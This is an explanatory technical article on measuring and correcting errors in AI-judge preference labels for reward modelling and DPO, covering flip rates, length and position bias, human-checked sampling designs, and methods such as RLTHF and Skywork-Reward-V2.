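# Correcting AI-judge preference labels with small human-verified preference sets

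## Background: preference training, AI judges and their errors

Preference training adjusts a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better answer. At first people supplied the labels, but since 2022 developers have increasingly used another AI model, called the judge. The judge costs far less than human labelers but makes both random and systematic errors. To correct for these errors, developers have people check a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, use these to estimate how the judge errs, and adjust the training on the rest of the judge's labels.

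### How comparisons train a model

Most preference training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of people preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

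where "≻" means "is preferred to" and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

Nobody observes these scores directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Write y_w for the answer labelled better and y_l for the other one. The margin is the score difference in favour of the labelled winner, m = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), and training minimises the average over all comparisons of

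loss = −log σ(m).

The loss is 0.69 when the reward model scores both answers equally, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and 2.13 at a margin of −2. Each comparison pushes its own margin upward with strength σ(−m), which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. A comparison on which the model disagrees with the label by 2 therefore pushes about seven times as hard as one on which it agrees by 2. This is efficient when the labels are correct. It is counterproductive for a flip, meaning a comparison on which the judge prefers the answer that the trusted label ranks lower, because a model that has learned the right ranking gets its strongest push from the wrong label.

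In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the finished reward model then scores new answers from the policy, which is the language model being trained. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known solution. For any score function r, the policy π that best balances score against penalty is

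π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the margin becomes

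m = β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)].

DPO trains the policy directly on the same loss, −log σ(m), with this margin as m. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved the probability of the worse one. The margin is then 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.14.

Reward modelling and DPO differ only in where the margin m comes from, so *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one loss and one margin for both. In both methods, a wrong label reverses the sign of m, so training minimises −log σ(−m) instead of −log σ(m). Corrections applied to the loss can therefore work for both.

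### From human labels to AI judges

RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels or more (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). *Constitutional AI*, the paper that makes this point, introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The researchers, at Anthropic, used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness. For each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model compared two answers using a written principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and picked the less harmful one. The researchers then trained a single reward model on both kinds of comparison.

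Unlike that experiment, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024), tested AI labels directly against human labels on the same tasks. On summarisation, human evaluators preferred both trained policies to the starting model, 71% of the time for the policy trained on AI labels and 73% for the one trained on human labels. When they compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. On harmless dialogue, 88% of the AI-trained policy's answers were rated harmless, against 76% of the human-trained policy's.

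The judge used for these results matched the human label on 78% of the summarisation comparisons, so its flip rate (ε, the probability that a judge label is a flip) was about 22%. People agree with one another on only 73–77% of comparisons in that dataset, so the judge looks about as good as a person. This somewhat overstates its accuracy, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summaries where the human labellers had been confident.

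The switch from human to AI labels was attractive largely because of price. Lee and colleagues estimated that a judge label cost about $0.06 and a human label $0.67 at 2023 prices, so 50,000 comparisons would cost $3,000 from the judge and $33,500 from people. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a second reason, which is that people struggle to evaluate the output of models that outperform them.

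At the same prices, a small amount of human checking is usually still affordable. One thousand human labels cost $670, excluding the cost of training annotators and hiring experts. Even at ten times that price, they would cost $6,700, which is small compared with the cost of labelling the whole dataset by hand. The difficulty of judging very capable models is harder to solve with money, because a human check is only as reliable as the checker's ability to tell which answer is better.

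### Random flips and systematic bias

How much damage a judge does depends on how its flips are distributed as well as on how many there are. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and the judge flips 20% of labels at random, whatever the answers contain. A then wins whenever people chose A and the label survived (0.9 × 0.8 = 72%), and also whenever people chose B and the label flipped (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%). The total is 74%. In general, if people prefer A with probability p, the judge's labels favour it with probability

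p′ = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Random flips at rate ε multiply the preference rate's distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε, here 0.6. As long as ε is below one half, most labels still favor the same response. The Bradley–Terry score gap between A and B falls from 2.2 to about 1.05, so the reward model still ranks A above B but underestimates the difference.

A judge that favours length might overturn 60% of the human labels that favour the shorter answer and none of those that favour the longer one. If people favour the shorter answer on a third of all comparisons, the overall flip rate is again 20%. But where A is the shorter answer, its 90% majority shrinks to 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, and a reward model trained on these labels learns to score B higher. This kind of error is called systematic bias. It follows a feature of the answers, such as length or the position in which the judge reads them, so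 it does not average out. Ten times as many labels from this judge would only give a more precise estimate of the 36%.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, make the same distinction for DPO. In a simplified model where the score is a weighted sum of features, plain DPO learns weights that point in the right direction if label flips are independent of the features and the features are symmetrically distributed. Flips tied to a feature can make the direction wrong even when only a minority of labels are flipped. Their simulations measured the angle between the learned and true weights, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The angle was about 0.15 with correct labels in both designs, 0.383 with random flips, and 0.591 with flips tied to an irrelevant feature.

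Random flips do substantial harm, as the 0.383 shows. The argument that they preserve direction holds for unlimited data, but real datasets are finite. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²) to detect a nearly even preference equally well. When Luo and colleagues trained a small language model with DPO on 19,852 comparisons and reversed some labels at random, its win rate against a model trained on the original labels fell to 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. A separate reward model picked the winners, so these figures measure quality as that model scores it.

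Evidence from other settings loosely supports the same conclusion. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) describes models that combine several judges' scores to predict human ratings. Their fit (R², the share of variation explained) stayed above 0.50 when random noise contaminated 30% of the training ratings. Consistent shifts in the ratings did more harm, and compression of the rating scale did the most, with fit dropping below 0.40 at 50% contamination. Because these two figures come from different contamination levels, they do not show how much more harmful compression is than random noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human raters, whose circumstances while rating can shift their labels in a consistent direction. It argues that a reward model will probably absorb such a shift, and that more data alone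 does not reliably remove it. A human-checked set is therefore trustworthy only if its labelers do not share a bias.

### Why pooling does not remove the bias

An obvious remedy is to add the human labels to the judge's labels and train on everything alike. This is pooled training. With n human labels and N judge labels, Frankel and colleagues write its loss as

pooled loss = n/(n + N) × (average loss on human labels) + N/(n + N) × (average loss on judge labels).

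If a developer pools 1,000 human labels with 50,000 judge labels, the human share is 1,000/51,000, or about 2% of the training signal. In the length example, A wins 90% of the human labels and 36% of the judge labels, so it wins 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 36%, or about 37%, of the pool. The pool still favors B, contrary to the human labels. The developer would need 17,500 human labels to bring A level with B. Adding more judge labels makes the problem worse. With 500,000 of them, the human share drops to 0.2%. Frankel and colleagues note that the pooled loss stays biased unless the judge's labels are perfect.

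Giving each human comparison extra weight increases its influence relative to the judge's labels but adds no information. As the weight grows, the result approaches the human-only training baseline. Human-only training avoids the judge's bias, but a model trained on only 1,000 comparisons will learn many patterns that appear in that sample by chance.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, tested pooling on summaries, using a judge they had deliberately biased towards longer ones. They used another AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5, in place of people, both to supply the trusted labels and to pick the winners. The judge agreed with the trusted labels 63% of the time. With 5% trusted labels, the DPO-trained policy beat reference summaries 67.1% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a policy trained entirely on trusted labels. Raising the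 trusted share to 30% increased the win rate only to 72.5%, closing a little over a third of the gap. The gap was smaller under a second evaluator not used in training, with win rates of 69.5% at 5% trusted labels, 72.9% at 30% and 77.2% at 100%.

Pooling AI and human labels can fail to help even when human labels are plentiful. Lee and colleagues added AI labels to a human summarisation dataset of about 92,000 comparisons. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. They left open whether a different mixture or order of training would do better.

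### The two sets of comparisons

Correction methods use the human labels to measure the judge's errors, which requires two sets of data. The human-checked set holds n comparisons, typically a few hundred to a few thousand, each with both a trusted human label and the judge's own label. The judge-labelled pool holds N comparisons, often tens of thousands or more, with only the judge's label. The judge must be the same model with the same instructions in both sets, or its errors in one will be a poor guide to its errors in the other. Frankel and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both arrange their data this way, by also running the judge on comparisons that people have already labelled. At $0.06 per comparison, running the judge on 1,000 of them costs an additional $60.

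The double labels distinguish cases that look identical in the pool. In 1,000 human-checked comparisons, each judge in the example above would disagree with people about 200 times. The judge that favours length would make all 200 errors on the roughly 333 comparisons where people chose the shorter answer. The judge that errs at random would make only about 67 of its errors there, and the other 133 where people chose the longer answer.

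## Collecting the human-checked comparisons

The human-checked set can measure the judge's errors only if its comparisons resemble the judge-labelled pool and its human labels are independent of the judge. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Draw comparisons at random from the pool that needs correcting.
2. Set some of them aside for testing, before any training.
3. Show annotators each prompt and its two answers in random order, without the judge's label.
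4. Collect extra labels on a random subset, to estimate how often people err.
5. Spend any remaining budget on comparisons where the judge looks wrong, and record each one's probability of selection.

### Drawing the sample

Judges make different errors on different prompts and answers, so a flip rate measured on an old public dataset may be wrong for a new pool. Comparisons from the pool itself avoid this problem and already have the judge's labels. If the judge has to label extra comparisons, its instructions and output format must stay the same. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, had one judge rate the same 500 comparisons in two output formats, a structured record and a bare rating. With the prompt and settings otherwise identical, the two sets of ratings matched on only 47.2% of the comparisons.

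The test portion should be a random sample, however the developer chooses the rest. Splitting by prompt is safest because it keeps comparisons that share a prompt on the same side of the split. Using the test comparisons indirectly, to choose between training runs or to decide what people should label next, will also make the final score look better than it should. The right size for the test portion depends on how small an improvement the developer wants to detect.

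### What annotators see

Annotators who see the judge's label tend to adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a pre-registered experiment in which 410 people tagged quotations from community discussions with themes. They measured GPT-4's accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra tags. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority tags of people working unaided, but the same output scored 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions did not save time. Adopting the judge's labels in comparisons would make the measured flip rate too low, though the effect may be smaller there because choosing between two answers is less open-ended than tagging themes.

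*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, used a blind protocol. Its annotation sheets hid the original labels and the automated judgements, listed the options in random order, and let annotators mark a case as uncertain.

Developers disagree about whether annotators may consult other AI models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) allowed internet searches but banned language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) allowed both, as long as the annotator made the final decision, and found that the help improved the labels. Its starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Adding data that people checked unaided raised this to 71.4, and adding data checked under the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants, raised it to 74.2. For measuring flips, however, an AI assistant is risky if it is the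 judge or a closely related model, because its errors can enter the human labels. A reasonable compromise is to allow search and code execution but ban the judge's model family.

Answer order affects people as well as judges. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1%, although stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The effect on judges is larger. When Jha swapped the answers, three judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons. The order shown to people should be randomised independently of the order shown to the judge, because a shared bias towards the second answer could otherwise look like agreement.

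The developer also needs a rule for ties before labelling starts. Jha compared expert and crowd labels on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two experts and two crowdworkers. The two groups named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on the rule for ties and split votes.

### Repeat labels and human error

Annotators also make mistakes, which distort the measured flip rate. Suppose a judge's true flip rate is 20% and annotators independently choose the wrong answer 10% of the time. The judge and the annotator disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of comparisons.

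Repeat labels make it possible to estimate the human error rate, h. If two annotators err independently at this rate, they disagree with probability

d = 2h(1 − h), which gives h = ½(1 − √(1 − 2d)).

If two annotators disagree on 18% of the repeated comparisons, each annotator's error rate h is 10%. A majority vote of three such annotators would be wrong with probability 3h² (1 − h) + h³, or 2.8%. Collecting three labels per comparison triples the cost, so a developer might do it only for the test portion and for the subset that measures human error.

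The formula doesn't account for errors that annotators share, such as a common preference for longer answers. Comparing different groups of annotators can reveal some of these errors. Jha examined 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. All three judges in the study agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A judge's flip rate therefore depends partly on which annotators the developer hires. Developers can check this later if they keep each annotator's individual labels.

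Filtering labels by agreement can hide human error. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped comparisons on which those three still differed widely. After this filtering, weighted Cohen's kappa, an agreement measure that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89. For the predecessor dataset, HelpSteer2, they report a kappa of 0.878 after similar filtering, while *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.389 for a larger version with 12,000 comparisons. Filtering probably explains most of that gap. Filtered labels are good for training, but an estimate of human error should use all the labels collected.

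Annotators who relabel a comparison should also judge it afresh, because asking them to confirm a recorded choice catches few mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 participants picked the better of two answers and then had to justify their choice. On 200 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they noticed only 9% of these swaps. The same participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, only 56.1% of the time, so developers should be wary of using old public labels as the trusted ones.

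### Random and targeted selection

In a random sample, every comparison in the pool has the same chance of selection, so the share of flips in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the pool's flip rate. But most of the human effort goes to labels that are already correct. With a 20% flip rate, 1,000 checks yield about 200 flips.

Targeted selection finds more. Suppose a reward model disagrees with the judge on 2,000 of the 10,000 comparisons in a pool. Half of these flagged labels are flips, compared with one in eight of the rest. The overall flip rate is again 20%. The developer checks 800 flagged comparisons and 200 others:

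| Group | In pool | Checked | Selection probability | Flips found | Weight | Weighted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 800 | 0.4 | 400 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 8,000 | 200 | 0.025 | 25 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | | 425 | | 2,000 |

The checks find more than twice as many flips as a random sample would, so the raw flip rate of 42.5% overstates the true rate by the same factor. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each checked comparison as 1 divided by its probability of selection. A flagged comparison then stands for 2.5 comparisons in the pool, and an unflagged one for 40. The weighted total is 2,000 flips out of 10,000 comparisons, or 20%. The same weights correct other averages over the human-checked set, such as the flip rate among long answers.

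Weighting works only if every comparison has some chance of being selected. If people check only flagged comparisons, no weight can recover the 1,000 flips among the unflagged ones.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, so a design that finds many flips can still estimate their overall rate poorly. If 30 of the 200 unflagged checks had been flips by chance, instead of 25, the estimate would rise to 22%. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's typical error, is about 1.9 percentage points with this design and 1.3 with a random sample of 1,000. The most precise split would be about 270 flagged and 730 unflagged comparisons, which is close to random sampling and lowers the standard error only to about 1.2.

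Predictions can recover some of the lost precision. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give an estimator that, applied to flips, becomes

flip rate = (1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (zᵢ − fᵢ) · sᵢ/πᵢ],

where the sum runs over all N comparisons in the pool. Here fᵢ is a model's predicted probability that comparison i is a flip, zᵢ is 1 if it really is one and 0 if not, sᵢ is 1 if people checked it and 0 if not, and πᵢ is its probability of selection. Because sᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, the ratio sᵢ/πᵢ averages to 1. On average the two fᵢ terms therefore cancel and leave zᵢ, so even bad predictions do not bias the estimate, provided they come from other data. Setting every fᵢ to 0 gives the simple weighting in the table. Good predictions help because the weights then multiply small differences. The variance of the estimate is

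(1/N) × {Var(z) + E[(z − f)² (1/π − 1)]},

where E denotes an average over the pool. The second term is large where predictions are poor and selection is unlikely. Zrnic and Candès therefore make the probability of selection proportional to the expected size of the model's error. In tests on opinion surveys, census data and protein data, this saved up to about 80% of the labels that classical methods needed.

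The savings depend on knowing where the model is likely to be wrong. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, warn that the approach is brittle when the uncertainty estimates are noisy. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) traces the high variance to extreme selection probabilities. A simple precaution is to set a minimum selection probability, such as 0.05, so that no comparison can have a weight above 20.

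Finding flips is still worthwhile for repairing training data, and close comparisons matter most. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a reward model's training data. The smaller of two reward models changed its preference on 40% of pairs when the reversed labels were for the comparisons with the smallest margins, and on 23% when they were for those with the largest. Some evidence suggests that selection can also take the judge's bias into account. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) reports accuracy 1.4 percentage points above human-only training (95% interval 0.3 to 2.5) on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The method's advantage over a simpler selection rule shrank as the number of judge labels grew.

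### RLTHF: relabelling where the reward model disagrees

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to decide which of the judge's labels people should replace. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method has four steps:

1. A judge, here GPT-4o, labels every comparison, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model computes the margin of each comparison. A large positive margin means that it agrees strongly with the judge's label, which is then probably correct. A low or negative margin suggests a flip or a hard case.
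3. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative margins. People then label comparisons starting just above that cut-off.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the judge labels with high margins. It leaves out the doubtful ones, and the cycle repeats.

To save effort, the researchers ran this cycle on a random quarter of each dataset and then used the final reward model to label the rest. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the full dataset (about 9,700 comparisons) raised accuracy on separate test comparisons from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for 7% (about 6,500 comparisons) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting labels beat the starting model 58.1% of the time on HH-RLHF and 62.3% on TL;DR, as judged by another AI model. The figures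 were 52.5% and 59.8% with the same number of human labels chosen at random, and 55.7% and 60.2% with human labels for the whole dataset.

We know less about the human effort required than these results suggest, because nobody labelled anything new. The human labels came from the existing datasets. Xu and colleagues had first trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the labels that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They did this to remove human mistakes, and policies trained on the altered labels did perform better. But labels changed to match one reward model are probably easier for another to learn, so 6% might not be enough with real annotators.

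The comparison with random selection also mixes the effect of choosing which labels humans check with the effect of how those labels are used in training. RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, but the random baseline only mixed its human labels into the judge's. In tests on HH-RLHF with a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, the full method reached 87.7% after five rounds. It reached 75.7% without any human labels, and 75.8% when it used targeted human labels but didn't repeat them or remove doubtful judge labels. Targeting therefore did little until the training data also gave the human labels more influence. This suggests that the training recipe matters a lot, and it fits the earlier finding that pooled training barely uses human labels.

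RLTHF does not estimate the judge's flip rate. People label only one part of the margin range, so most comparisons have no chance of being selected, and weighting the labeled ones cannot recover the overall rate. GPT-4o's error rate on HH-RLHF, about a quarter, was known only because every comparison already had a reference label.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: human labels as a guide for judges

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI used human labels to guide AI judges on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million public comparisons, kept 26 million, and trained a family of reward models on those. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons. The paper gives no exact number, but fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

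The first stage covered about a million comparisons in eight rounds. People labelled a "gold" set and AI judges labelled a larger "silver" set. In each round, the system trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set. For every gold comparison the model got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar comparisons from the unchecked pool. For each one the model got right, the system retrieved fewer the more confident the model was. AI judges then labelled the retrieved comparisons, with similar gold examples and their human labels in the prompt.

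The second stage needed no further human labels. The researchers trained a separate reward model on the gold set alone. They kept a public comparison if its existing label matched the preference of this model and of either the best first-stage reward model or the AI judges. They also tried reversing the labels of discarded comparisons and adding them back.

Two ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, help isolate the human labels. In the first round, filtering new data with AI judges alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar gold examples added 0.9 points over judges working without them. The second ablation ran all eight rounds with and without human input:

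| Training data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human labels | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human labels | 79.0 |
| Filtered and corrected without human labels | 74.5 |
| Filtered and corrected with human labels | 83.0 |

Human labels therefore added 4.8 points when the system only filtered labels and 8.5 points when it also reversed them. This is stronger evidence for the value of human effort than RLTHF provides, because people did the labelling. It does not show that a few thousand labels would be enough, and part of the gain may come from the AI tools that annotators used.

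The gold set is a poor basis for estimating an overall flip rate. AI judges working alone matched its labels on 75% of objective comparisons and 63% of subjective ones. But annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they could not decide, which probably makes the judges look better than they would on the whole pool. The search for comparisons similar to the reward model's mistakes probably makes them look worse. Without selection probabilities, neither effect can be corrected. The researchers also used the gold set to choose between versions of the reward model, so it could not serve as an untouched test set.

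To check the second stage, Liu and colleagues returned to random sampling. People judged samples of the comparisons whose labels the filter had kept or reversed, and agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals.

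## Measuring the judge's errors

The simplest measure of a judge's errors is how often it disagrees with the annotators on the human-checked set. The calculations below assume this set is a random sample. If the developer selected comparisons with unequal probabilities, the inverse-probability weights from the previous section apply to every count.

### One flip rate

Suppose the judge and the annotators choose different answers in 66 of 300 comparisons. The disagreement rate d is 22%, with a standard error of √(0.22 × 0.78/300), or 2.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is 22% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 4.7 points. With 1,000 comparisons the margin would be 2.6 points, and with 3,000 it would be 1.5.

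This formula breaks down for small counts. If the judge makes no errors in 20 comparisons, the formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval is safer:

[d + z²/(2n) ± z√(d(1 − d)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

It runs from 0% to 16% for no disagreements in 20, and from 17.7% to 27.0% for 66 in 300.

### Allowing for human error

The annotators' own mistakes also affect the disagreement rate, as the previous section noted. If each annotator errs with probability h, independently of the judge, then

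d = ε(1 − h) + (1 − ε)h = h + ε(1 − 2h), which gives ε = (d − h)/(1 − 2h).

With d = 22% and h = 10%, the judge's own flip rate is (0.22 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20), or 15%. Dividing by 0.8 also widens the margin of error from 4.7 points to 5.9, even if h is known exactly. If the developer estimated h from repeat labels on 100 comparisons, the margin is about 7 points, so the flip rate could plausibly be from 8% to 22%.

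The independence assumption matters more than the sampling error. If the judge and the annotator are both wrong on a share c of comparisons, then d = ε + h − 2c in general, and

ε = d − h + 2c.

If the judge and the annotators err independently, the share of pairs that both mislabel, c, is the product of their error rates, here 15% × 10% = 1.5%. But c could be anything from zero to 10%, the full human error rate, so the same 22% disagreement is compatible with flip rates from 12% to 32%. If the judge also makes half of the annotators' errors, the true flip rate is 22%, which equals the raw disagreement rate, and adjusting the estimate to 15% has made it worse.

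Annotators and the judge are likely to make some of the same errors, partly because some comparisons are hard for everyone. Suppose half the comparisons are close calls, on which the annotators err 18% of the time and the judge 27%, and the rest are easy, with error rates of 2% and 3%. The judge's overall flip rate is 15%, but the formula gives 12.6%. Applying the formula separately to close and easy comparisons fixes this. Splitting the comparisons this way doesn't correct for a bias that annotators and the judge share, such as a preference for confident-sounding answers, which is a reason to have experts relabel part of the set.

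A second AI model is a poor substitute for those experts. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added irrelevant cues to comparisons and recorded which verdicts changed. They tested ordinary language models and "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The two kinds of judge changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, and the prompt effects had a correlation of 0.95. Some of this overlap may come from shared ancestry, since five of the eight typed models derive from the Qwen family.

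Human error can also be larger than 10%. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) gives a human–human agreement rate of 64.6% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with expert labels. If each comparison were a forced choice between two answers, that rate would imply an h of about 23%, but MT-Bench allows ties, which probably inflate the figure. With h at 23%, a disagreement rate of 22% would produce a negative flip rate. A negative result suggests that the estimate of h is too high or that the errors are not independent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also cautions against treating human labels as exact, after a study in which different annotators judged the same pairs in opposite orders.

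### Breaking the rate down

An overall flip rate does not distinguish random flips from systematic bias. To distinguish them, the developer has to compare flip rates between groups of comparisons, and the groups shrink quickly with each further split. The table splits the human-checked set evenly by answer order, then by three bands of length difference, five topics and two levels of closeness. The margins assume a flip rate of 22% in every group.

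| Breakdown | Groups | Per group, n = 300 | Margin (points) | Per group, n = 2,000 | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 300 | ±4.7 | 2,000 | ±1.8 |
| Order | 2 | 150 | ±6.6 | 1,000 | ±2.6 |
| Order and length | 6 | 50 | ±11.5 | 333 | ±4.4 |
| Order, length and topic | 30 | 10 | ±26 | 67 | ±9.9 |
| All four | 60 | 5 | ±36 | 33 | ±14 |

With 300 comparisons, a developer can realistically split the data by only one feature at a time and detect only large differences in the judge's error rate. The gap between two groups of 150 has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With 2,000 comparisons, the developer can split by two features at once. Studying more than two requires a model that predicts the judge's errors from several features together.

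Splitting the comparisons by whether the human-preferred answer appeared first or second can reveal position bias. A judge that favours the first position might have a flip rate of 12% when the human-preferred answer appeared first and 32% when it appeared second. The overall rate is still 22%, but the 20-point gap is well outside the margin of error.

**Length.** The direction of the judge's errors is more informative about length bias than their number. Suppose the judge chose the longer answer in 45 of the 66 disagreements and the shorter one in 21. McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, gives (|45 − 21| − 1)²/66 = 8.0, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the judge chooses longer answers more often than people do. Before calling this length bias, the developer must also rule out random flips, which push choices towards an even split. Random flips might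 explain the result if people usually preferred the shorter answer. They cannot explain it if people preferred the longer answer in two-thirds of comparisons, because random flips would then have favoured the shorter answer in about 44 of the 66 disagreements.

A judge's error rate can vary with topic. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. GPT-4o disagreed with the reference labels on 17% of comparisons in MT-Bench, 12% in RewardBench, and 33% in JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding. Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 15%, 6% and 4%, respectively. A flip rate measured on one mixture of topics can therefore be badly wrong for another, and so can a ranking of judges.

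AI judges are least consistent when two answers are nearly equal in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), six small models compared school texts that teachers had already ranked for readability. When the order of the two texts was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Across the six judges and two sets of texts, consistency on the furthest pairs correlated strongly (0.90) with how well a judge recovered the teachers' ranking, but consistency on the closest pairs did not correlate reliably with it.

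Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing the verdict on two answers whose scores differ by Δ changes the log-likelihood by |Δ|, which is why a flip on a close pair has little effect on the fitted scores. Flips on clear-cut pairs are more worrying because they suggest that the judge's criteria differ from people's. The small effect of close flips need not conflict with Wu's earlier finding that reversing the closest labels changed more of a reward model's preferences. Wu counted changed preferences, and a small shift in scores can reverse many close pairs without disturbing the overall ranking much.

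Closeness is difficult to measure without complete human rankings, which Brocai and Becker had but developers rarely do. The margins of a reward model trained on the judge's labels are a risky substitute because they contain the judge's biases. Split votes among several annotators are more independent of the judge, but nobody has systematically tested how well they track closeness.

### Position bias

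Position bias is easy to measure because doing so requires no human labels. The developer shows the judge each pair of answers once in each order. If the judge picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different answer each time, and the pair counts as a reversal.

The reversal rate also gives a lower bound on the flip rate. When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, one of its two verdicts must conflict with the trusted label, so the flip rate averaged over both orders is at least half the reversal rate. The three judges in Jha's study reversed 24% to 45% of their verdicts, so their flip rates on those comparisons must have been at least 12% to 22%. The true rates may be much higher, since a judge can be wrong in both orders.

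Some judges change their verdicts when they receive the same prompt again, so not every reversal comes from position bias. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change when the positions are swapped. If swapping changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 9%, the excess is 3 percentage points. The direction of the reversals also helps distinguish bias from noise, since noise alone should favour both positions equally. *BayesJudge* (2026), which fits a statistical model to paired swaps, reports 908 order-dependent verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of summaries. Haiku favoured the second position in 794 of them and the first position in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, split 68 to 38, with the rest inconsistent in other ways.

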